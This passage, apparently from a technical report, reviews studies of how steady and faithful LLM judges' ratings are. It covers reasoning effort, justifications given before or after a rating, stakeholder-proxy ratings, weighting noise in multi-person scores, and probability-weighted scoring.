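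In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether judges do better when they reason for longer. Ten models decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct, with the right answer included in the prompt. Accuracy was 96.5% at the default reasoning setting and 96.4% at the low one. Leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer, was 69.2% and 66.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Changing the reasoning setting changed 2.0% of verdicts, though repeating the same call might have changed as many. Changing the model changed 4.1%. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, the figures were 13.5% for the reasoning setting and 36.5% for the model.

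Reasoning may still be useful for judging. The study compared low effort with medium effort, not with no reasoning, and the prompt included the correct answer, which left the judges less to work out. The reference verdicts also came partly from agreement among the judges, which could hide mistakes they all made.

More reasoning also did little to reduce scale sensitivity in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. When the scale gained or lost negative numbers, raising three models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting cut the share of texts that changed category by 2.6 percentage points. When only the number of points on the scale changed, the average share didn't fall, and for Qwen3.8 27B the share rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

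## Does a written justification make ratings less arbitrary?

The usual advice is also to ask the judge for a reason with its rating, in the hope that having to justify the rating will make the judge base it on the text. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a judge can give the same arbitrary rating on every call.

A rating is arbitrary if it rests on a feature the judge hallucinated. For example, the judge might call one of the bank's replies "good" for giving the branch's opening hours when the reply doesn't mention them. The bank can catch this by reading the reply. A rating is also arbitrary if it would stay the same when the feature it supposedly rests on changed. Suppose the judge calls a reply "poor" for leaving out a fee. If the bank adds only the fee and gets "poor" again, the missing fee may have had nothing to do with the rating. The opposite failure is a rating that changes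 when nothing relevant has, for example when the bank adds a note about who wrote the reply.

### Before or after the rating

A written reason can influence a judge's rating only if the judge writes it before the rating. An instruction to justify the rating afterwards can still affect it, because the instruction is part of the prompt. Many newer models also reason in hidden text before they write anything visible, and their ratings can depend on that reasoning.

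Having the judge write its reason before the rating could make ratings steadier. If a reply leaves out a fee and the judge's reason mentions the omission on every call, the ratings should converge. But the variation can also just move to an earlier point in the judge's output, where it writes the reason.

Take the reply for which the label prompt gave "good" a probability of 0.6 and "excellent" 0.4. Suppose the judge now writes a reason first, which opens with a small fault on 60% of calls and with praise on the other 40%. After the fault, "good" has a probability of 0.98, and after the praise it has a probability of 0.03. Over many calls,

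$$P(\text{good}) = 0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.60.$$

Within any one call the final choice is nearly certain, yet repeated calls disagree as often as before. For a rating $Y$ and a reason $R$, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid R)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]).$$

If the two labels are one level apart, the total variance here is 0.24 with or without a reason. Without a reason, all of it arises when the software draws the label, whereas with a reason only 0.023 arises there and the other 0.217 comes from differences between the reasons. A bank that looked only at the probability of the final label would think the judge far steadier than it is. Researchers have measured this sharpening of the label probabilities directly, and it matters for any method that calculates scores from them.

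Even at temperature zero, a near-tie between two possible next tokens can change a judge's output from one run to the next. A judge that writes a paragraph before its rating also has far more chances to diverge this way than one that writes a single word.

### Early comparisons

Chiang and Lee (2023) ran the best-known early test in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rate news summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. One prompt allowed only a number, a second left the answer unrestricted, a third asked for a rating and then an explanation, and a fourth asked for an analysis and then a rating. They averaged 20 ratings per text and correlated the averages with human ratings. Each dataset covers four qualities, such as coherence, and the table gives the average correlation over the four.

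| Prompt | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Unrestricted answer | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Ratings were clearly better when the prompt asked for reasons, but the reasons themselves can't explain most of the gain. On SummEval, the prompt that put the explanation last achieved 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement, although that explanation came too late to affect the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation leads ChatGPT to choose ratings that are easier to explain, which tend to be closer to human ones. A simpler possibility is that the instruction to give only a score made the ratings worse, since the unrestricted prompt also raised the correlations even though ChatGPT usually answered it with only a number.

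Chiang and Lee also lowered the temperature and added opening instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to act as a human annotator. Correlations with human ratings fell noticeably when the prompt asked only for a number, but mostly held for the two prompts that asked for an explanation. Each rating was an average of 20 calls, however, so the test doesn't show how much a single rating varies when the call is repeated.

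Two studies of dialogue ratings found that it matters whether an LLM judge gives its reasons before or after its rating. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), asking for the analysis first gave better results than asking for the rating first on 85% of the evaluation measures. When the rating came first, it sometimes didn't match the reason that followed. In one setting in *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4's mean score for 25 sets of dialogues was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. The gap generally shrank when the researchers removed some special rules from the prompt. A bank that rejects replies below a fixed score would need to reset its cut-off after changing the order.

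Whatever the judge writes before a rating can influence that rating, even if it isn't a good reason for it. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of a summary in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. If the bank asks for ratings of accuracy, tone and helpfulness in one answer, it may get much the same rating three times.

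### Taking the explanation away

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent test. It gave thirteen judges a standard prompt, which asked for an explanation and then a verdict, and an alternative that asked for the verdict alone. Each of the 650 questions had six answers, and the judges compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. A pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts conflict, for example because the judge picked whichever answer came first. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of unstable pairs for some of the judges.

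| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
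| Average of all thirteen | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues think that weaker judges need to reason aloud and some of the strongest do not. This fits Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-4o-mini, the second least stable judge on the hard set, improved when it stopped explaining.

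Most of this instability probably comes from the order of the answers rather than random sampling. When Feng and colleagues varied the temperature of a small Qwen judge from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of unstable pairs in the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%. Explanations may therefore make order matter less in easy comparisons, but their effect on variance between repeated runs is still unclear.

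The judges in this study also scored answers one at a time, which is closer to what the bank wants. Feng and colleagues checked how often a judge gave the higher score to the answer it chose in a direct comparison. Without explanations, this agreement fell for nine of the thirteen judges on the easy set and rose for nine on the hard set. Explanations seem to help least where the differences in quality are small, which is also where ratings are most likely to vary.

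Writing criteria once for each question may work better than writing a new justification for every rating. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write its own grading criteria for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, instability on the hard set fell by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A new justification doesn't prevent this, because a judge can praise brevity in one call and detail in another. More reasoning effort also made one model steadier in this study, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that it had almost no effect on judges' accuracy.

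### Are the reasons true?

Even a reason that had no influence on the rating could be useful if it described the text correctly. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B score from 0 to 100 how badly an answer hallucinated and then give a reason. Human checkers accepted the reason as correct and comprehensive in 18 of 20 cases where the judge scored answers for faulty reasoning, and in 19 of 20 where it scored them for claims that the source didn't support.

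These are good results for a small model, but the samples are tiny. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The judge also wrote its reason after giving its final score, so the checkers could confirm that the reason fitted the score but could not tell whether it had produced the score.

The judge may have based some of its scores on faults that weren't there. Lee and colleagues ran a separate, model-assisted audit of 1,000 answers and found at least one unsupported claim in 577 of them. The judge had given 786 of the answers a hallucination score of 70 or more, so the audit found no unsupported claim in at least 209 of those. Many of these scores may still be fair, since half the answers came from runs that targeted faulty reasoning, which doesn't require an unsupported claim. An expert independently scored 50 answers and came within 10 points of the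 judge on 45 of them.

### A true reason may not settle the score

Two graders can notice the same fault and still disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, for example, three examiners and 26 language models graded the same Thai bar-exam essays out of 10. On a question about company directors, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

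The official grading rules allow both readings. They give 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with "good" reasoning, but don't specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing. The examiners agreed well on the two questions with clear rules (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but less than would be expected by chance on this one (−0.34).

Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers average scores in or near the higher range, and only one, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner. "The answer omits the decisive section" would have been true whether the score was a 2 or a 7. A grader also needs a rule for how much an omission should lower the rating. The bank could include one in its level descriptions, for example that a reply with a missing fee can't be rated above "average".

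A reason can also be true but leave out other faults that would produce the same result on their own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this in systems that apply fixed rules, such as those for welfare benefits. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and a home it could live in, and either fact disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the family's assets are too high. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the system will reject it again because of the home.

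In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar tested, at least 95% of requests with two or more separate grounds for denial had no single correct reason that the person could fix to get approval. LLM judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge noticed the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

The same thing can happen when the bank edits a reply to test the judge. Suppose a reply leaves out a fee and also gives the wrong phone number, and the judge mentions only the fee. If the bank adds the fee, the judge might still rate the reply "poor", even though the omission had counted against it. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the judge made up its reason. A score from 0 to 100 gives a better test because it can rise from 15 to 22 when a label would stay the same.

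### Did the stated reason cause the rating?

A judge may give a true and relevant reason when something else decided its rating. Researchers can detect this by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the reasons mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges this way on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels.

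On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer carried the newer date than when it carried the older one, but it never mentioned the dates in its justifications. With stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its justifications on factual questions, and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. With stories, these rates fell to 5% and 0%, although both judges' choices still shifted by about 30 points.

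Preferring a newer answer to a factual question isn't necessarily a mistake, since a 1950 answer could be out of date. But someone reading the judges' reasons would usually not have learned that the date played a part. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, so the reasons could not have caused the choices. These judges are also fairly old, and a judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often.

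Making the judge collect evidence first can reduce the effect of such labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open models pairs of summaries. In most pairs, the same language model had written both summaries of the same content. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising method. After the judge gave a verdict, the researchers told it that the labels were the wrong way round. Judges that gave a verdict and a short explanation changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases.

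Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, and verdicts still changed in 76–82% of cases. One reason may be that the printed prompt still put the verdict before the explanation. A stricter procedure reduced the rate to 5–22%. It required the judge to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict.

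Some of that improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the stricter procedure declared a tie in 82–94% of cases, while judges that gave an immediate verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two versions of the same content, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences that could reverse. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. Still, quotations have a practical advantage over general reasons, because the bank can automatically check whether the quoted words appear in the reply.

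Both experiments changed the labels but not the texts, so they can reveal a cause missing from the judge's justification but can't confirm that the causes given there affected the score. To test that, researchers would have to edit a feature cited in the justification, such as the missing fee, and compare the effect on the score with that of an equally large edit elsewhere in the text.

### When the answer comes with its own explanation

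Judges can also accept more wrong answers when the answers come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models that can process images to decide whether answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures were correct. Each judge saw the same answer with and without a supporting explanation from another model. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning.

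The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when an explanation came with them. Cai and colleagues therefore separated the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the general willingness to accept an answer. If a judge rejects a share $C$ of wrong answers and a share $I$ of correct ones, then

$$d' = z(C) - z(I), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(C) + z(I)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Using the averages over all 14 judges:

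| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The explanations made the judges much more lenient and hardly any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The change barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

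The ratings depended on the explanation's content as well as its presence. Text that could have accompanied any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications.

These explanations came with the answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test reasons that judges write themselves. A similar effect is plausible, though, because a judge that writes a convincing case for a reply then computes its rating from that text. The risk is more immediate if the bank uses one judge to check another. The second judge should rate the reply before it sees the first judge's explanation, because a convincing explanation may lead it to accept a wrong rating.

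## How steady are ratings when the model speaks for a stakeholder?

So far the bank has asked a judge how good a reply is. It could instead use the model as a stakeholder proxy, rating replies as a customer in debt would, or a compliance officer who checks that replies meet the law. A proxy's ratings can go wrong in two extra ways. The model has to guess someone else's opinion, often from very little information. And if the bank wants one score that covers everybody a reply affects, that score depends on how much weight each person gets. If the prompt doesn't set the weights, they can change from one call to the next.

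### Guessing one person's rating

Researchers can rarely check a proxy's guess against the person's real rating, but *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) did so for about 10,000 baseball fans. Each fan had rated a game from 0 to 10 and written a comment. GPT models then predicted the rating from the comment alone. The test ran on a platform owned by the researchers' company.

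GPT-4.1's predictions of fans' ratings were very steady. Redesigning the prompt left the prediction unchanged for 79% of fans and moved it by more than one point for only 0.2%. But with the better of the two prompts, only 69% of predictions were within a point of the fan's own rating, and 86% of the rest were too low.

One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but that a vendor had been very unpleasant. The fan gave an 8 and the model predicted a 4. The fan didn't say how much each of these things mattered, and Hong and colleagues argue that no prompt can recover information that isn't in the text. They think the models also give complaints too much weight, perhaps because complaints and low ratings go together in online reviews. The newer GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 with the same prompt.

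Grouping the predictions into broad categories helped at the satisfied end of the scale. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time when it placed a fan in the most satisfied group, but only 57% of the time when it placed one in the least satisfied group. A bank that used a proxy's "poor" ratings to find unhappy customers would find most of them, along with many who were fairly content.

The redesigned prompt also asked for a reason, but the model wrote it after the rating, so the reason can't explain the small improvement.

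### Playing an expert

A fan's comment at least describes the fan's experience, but a model speaking for a stakeholder often gets only a job title and a few background facts. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Six models, most of them now old, then answered the same survey ten times in the role of each professional.

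The survey had single-choice questions, multiple-choice questions and ratings from 1 to 5, and the real experts disagreed with one another on all three. On single-choice questions they split between several plausible answers, and on multiple-choice questions they chose different sets of options. The models tended to give moderate answers that resembled general best practice, even when the roles differed. When a model answered ten times as the same person, its answers matched only partly, and its agreement with the real experts was low overall.

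These results can't show whether a proxy is steadier with labels than with numbers, because Giarimpampa and colleagues measured each type of question differently. They used the share of identical answers for single-choice questions, the overlap between sets of answers for multiple-choice questions, and the distance between medians for ratings.

The models looked much steadier when they described a whole group. Asked for the answers of 20 practitioners from an earlier study, each model produced almost the same percentages on all ten runs. How close those percentages came to the real ones depended on the measure. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shape of two distributions, made the models look accurate. Chi-square divergence made most of them look poor, because it divides each squared error by the share of real people who chose that answer:

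$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's share for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the real share. If 2% of people choose an answer and the model predicts 10%, the error adds 0.32. If 50% choose it and the model predicts 58%, the error adds only 0.013. The models therefore missed mainly by giving too much weight to rare answers.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also had models simulate yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Each model gave nearly the same answers each time, but none reproduced the year-to-year changes in what practitioners reported.

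### When a role should change the rating

A proxy that gave the same rating in every role would be perfectly steady but useless. The bank needs ratings to vary somewhat between roles, provided they vary in the right way.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPT-5.4's ratings changed with the role it was given. The model rated explanations of predictions, such as a list of the factors behind a forecast that a customer would leave a phone company, as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. For each of eight qualities, it gave a score from 1 ("very poor") to 7 ("excellent") and a one-sentence reason. The table gives an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the role explained.

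| Quality of the explanation | Variation explained by role |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 71% |
| Overall understandability | 63% |
| Clarity | 60% |
| Usefulness for deciding what to do | 47% |
| Help in trusting the prediction the right amount | 30% |
| Enough information to judge the prediction | 21% |
| Faithfulness to the predicting model's reasoning | 7% |
| Openness about how that model works | 4% |

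This pattern makes sense because how simple an explanation seems depends on who reads it, whereas its faithfulness does not. The end user generally gave the lowest scores, as one might expect. But the prompt described this person as having no technical background and just wanting "a clear, simple explanation", which is close to an instruction about what to mark down. The model may have been acting out that description instead of predicting what real end users would say.

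The human check was inconclusive. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate a few of the explanations, then compared the people's average ratings with the model's averages across all four roles. The rank correlation was 0.69, but it pooled four explanations and eight qualities, so it partly reflects agreement that explanations are clearer than they are useful. For usefulness alone the correlation was −0.89, though with only four explanations this could easily be chance. They didn't repeat any calls, so the study doesn't show how steady the model's ratings were within a role.

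### Answering in words first

One way to get a rating from a proxy is to let it answer in ordinary words and then convert the words to a number. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), who work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, tried this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each respondent's age, income and other details, and asked the models the same question.

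When the models had to answer with a digit, they usually wrote 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most real people had answered 4 or 5. In the alternative method, the model wrote a short reply such as "I'd probably buy it", and software compared its meaning with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The comparison uses embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If $s_r$ is the similarity to the statement for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is essentially

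$$p_r = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})}.$$

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.64. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.14. Dividing by the total of 0.40 gives probabilities of 0%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 35%, with an average rating of 4.05.

Maier and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, in which a second call to the same model turned the written reply into a digit. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The first column of figures is the correlation between the model's and people's average ratings of the products, as a share of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human surveys. The second is the similarity between the two distributions of ratings, where 1 means identical.

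| Method | Share of attainable correlation | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 80% | 0.26 |
| Words, then a digit from the same model | 85% | 0.72 |
| Words, then text similarity | 90% | 0.88 |

Asking for words first clearly worked better than asking for a digit alone. But the realistic distribution is less impressive than it looks, because converting the words to ratings creates some of the spread. In the example above, a single sentence counts partly as a 2, a 3, a 4 and a 5, so the ratings would appear to vary even if 200 simulated customers all wrote that sentence. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on new ones.

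A further test shows that the distribution of simulated ratings can become more realistic even as the ratings become much less informative about which products people prefer. When the researchers removed all personal details from Gemini's prompt, its simulated customers became generally positive, like real ones. The similarity of its distributions rose to 0.91, but its share of the attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%.

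The middle method is the closest to asking a judge for a reason before its rating. Its second call included example statements for each rating, which Maier and colleagues found necessary to stop the ratings from bunching. As with ordinary judges, the gain may come as much from describing the levels as from having the model write in words. The study didn't measure repeat variance.

### Combining two people's ratings

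Now suppose the bank wants one score that reflects both a customer, who wants a quick answer, and a compliance officer, who wants every warning included. If their satisfaction scores are $u_1$ and $u_2$ and the customer's weight is $w$, the total is

$$R = w u_1 + (1-w) u_2.$$

Changing the weight by $\Delta w$ changes the total by $\Delta w\,(u_1 - u_2)$. The table compares two replies, scored out of 10.

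| | Customer | Compliance officer | Total if $w=0.5$ | Total if $w=0.6$ | Total if $w=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Balanced reply | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The balanced reply always gets a 6, because both people are equally satisfied. The short reply's score drops by 0.6 points, from above the balanced reply's to below it, although neither person's opinion has changed. A judge asked for one overall score doesn't have to state its weights, so the bank wouldn't know why the ranking had flipped.

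Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, call this weighting noise. For $n$ people whose weights all drift with variance $\sigma_w^2$, they show that it adds a variance of

$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_w^2\,\text{Var}(u),$$

where $\text{Var}(u)$ is the variance of satisfaction between people. With two people this reduces to $\sigma_w^2 (u_1-u_2)^2$, as in the example. The first factor grows with the number of people, but each person's weight is also smaller in a larger group and may drift less. Whether weighting noise grows is therefore something to measure.

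### Travel plans for two to eight people

Zheng and colleagues tested this with travel plans for groups whose members had different budgets, diets and interests. They took five real requests, expanded each to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers, and wrote a good, a medium and a bad plan for each group, making 60 plans. They then wrote 55 reworded versions of every plan, for instance by discussing the travellers in a different order, without changing the itinerary or how it treated each traveller. Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored all the versions from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and scored each original plan five times.

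For the medium and good plans, the average variances were:

| Travellers | Exact repeats | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 |

With eight travellers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much variance as repetition. A variance of 1.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of just over one point, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. In one three-person plan, changing only the order of the travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

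Scores were less steady for larger groups. The variance from rewording and the variance from repetition both nearly doubled between two travellers and eight, so their ratio was about the same at each end, and both peaked at groups of five. The judges differed a lot. Gemini gave identical scores on every repeat, so all of its variance came from rewording, and for medium plans this grew almost sevenfold. For DeepSeek's scores of medium plans for eight people, the two variances were almost equal (1.31 and 1.32), which suggests that rewording added little to its ordinary noise. With bad plans, the variance from rewording fell as groups grew, probably because most scores were already near the bottom of the scale. All these results come from five requests, so the exact growth rates are uncertain.

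### One score, a rubric or a score for each person?

Zheng and colleagues then had Gemini score the medium and good plans in several ways. Gemini's scores did not vary across repeated runs, so the figures below show only the effect of rewording.

| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Rubric: five qualities with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
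| Checklist: yes-or-no questions | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Score per person, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Score per person, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

With two travellers, the single overall score was the steadiest method, so a bank with only a customer and a compliance officer to consider may not get steadier ratings by scoring each separately. With eight travellers, the overall score was twice as variable as separate scores for each person, weighted equally. The rubric was also steady, but it rated general qualities such as a realistic timetable and gave fairness between travellers a weight of only 15%.

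The checklist did worst for nearly every group size, even though yes or no is the simplest categorical rating. With eight travellers it included 24 questions about individual needs, and changing one answer would move the score by less than 0.4 points. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points, so a rewording typically flipped a net four or more answers in the same direction. Breaking a rating into many small labels won't steady it if the same change of wording affects many of them at once.

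When the judge chose the weights, changes in the weights explained on average only 2–7% of the variance in ratings. Most of the rest came from unsteady estimates of how satisfied each person was. Yet for eight travellers, equal weights cut the variance by a quarter, from 0.96 to 0.72. Most of that reduction probably came from averaging out the errors in the eight satisfaction scores, rather than from keeping the weights fixed. When a judge puts 30% of the weight on one traveller, errors in that traveller's score affect the rating more.

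In individual cases, the weights can still change a score enough to decide which of two similar plans wins. One plan for five people had satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. In one rewording, Gemini gave the two unhappiest travellers 60% of the total weight, up from an average of 48%, and the plan's score fell by 0.69 points.

The obvious fix is to choose the weights before the judge sees any plan. Averaging many calls doesn't replace this step, because the average reflects the weights the judge tends to use, which may not be the ones the bank would choose. Zheng and colleagues set their weights with a formula that favours people whose needs are hard to meet. In their illustration, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give a total of 0.72, while the formula puts two thirds of the weight on the first traveller and gives 0.55. Both totals are perfectly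 stable, so the choice between them has to be based on fairness rather than variance.

They also trained a travel-planning model with this method as its reward. On 650 new tasks it scored 7.07 for group satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for a model trained on single overall scores, and it treated travellers more evenly. The method also used software to check facts and constraints, so the fixed weights may not explain all of the improvement.

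### Asking for the average person

Asking how the bank's average customer would rate a reply hides the weights without removing them, as Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) found in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*. They had models rate, from 1 to 6, how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men average 2 and women average 4, a population made up of both can't average 5.

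The simulated averages often broke this rule. Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics, with four ways of describing the average person. The average person could plausibly fall between the men and the women on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations. A single fixed mix of men and women could plausibly explain a model's answers across a whole topic in 19 combinations. Some of those 19 results mean little, because for one model any mix from all men to all women fitted the data.

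Random noise may explain some of these failures. If a model gave women, men and the average person the same opinion, noise would put the average person's rating between the other two only a third of the time. Several newer models came close to giving all three the same opinion. On claims about abortion, GPT-5-mini's simulated women and men differed by just 0.1 points, understating the gap in a small human survey by 1.9 points. Older GPT-3.5 models had the opposite fault, with gaps of 2 to 3.4 points between women and men.

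Training a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims brought the gaps between its ratings for men and women into line with the survey on every topic, but its ratings for the average person then passed the first test less often. It is safer for the bank to collect ratings for each group separately and calculate the average itself, weighting each group by its share of the bank's customers.

### Labels and reasons in a stakeholder's role

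None of these studies compared labels such as excellent, good, average and poor with numbers when the model spoke for a stakeholder, or tested whether giving a reason made the labels steadier, so the case for using labels in that role is indirect. XAI-Arena came closest. It used scores from "very poor" to "excellent" with a reason for each, but the reasons came after the scores, and it didn't test a second rating format.

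Unlike an average of numbers, labels allow a rule that needs no weights. The bank could ask for a label on behalf of each person and reject any reply that gets a "poor". This removes the noise from weighting, but a single borderline label can then decide the outcome, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows. If each proxy has a 5% chance of giving an acceptable reply a stray "poor", and the errors are independent, the bank would wrongly reject that reply 10% of the time with two people and 34% with eight.

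## Can a judge give fine-grained scores without the noise?

So far the bank has had to choose between four labels, which leave many replies tied, and a 0–100 scale, on which the judge mostly uses the same few numbers. It can avoid this choice by keeping a short scale and calculating a finer score from it. To do this, it could use the probability the model gives each possible answer, read the model's internal state, average several answers, or add up the answers to many simple questions.

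### Weighting each level by its probability

A judge's written rating doesn't show how close the other ratings came. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. At temperature zero, the written rating is the mode, 4. The probability-weighted score is the mean:

$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.2.$$

If the bank drew ratings at temperature 1 instead, each would have a standard deviation of 0.6, and their average would approach 4.2 over many calls. The weighted score gives 4.2 in one call. It is also more stable when two labels are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the token scores that flips the written label barely changes the weighted score.

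The method also works for labels, once the bank codes them from 1 to 4. A reply with a probability of 0.6 for "good" and 0.4 for "excellent" scores 3.4, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 3.1. At temperature zero, the judge would label both "good".

The 2023 paper *G-Eval*, which introduced a method for rating text with language models, made the idea well known but didn't compare the mean with the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two using GPT-4o and three small open models. It tested three ways of judging pairs of responses, with and without written reasoning, on two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 42 of the 48 combinations.

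The table shows their results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The judges scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9, and a tie counted as half right.

| Judge | Reasoning first, mode | Reasoning first, mean | Score only, mode | Score only, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
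| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

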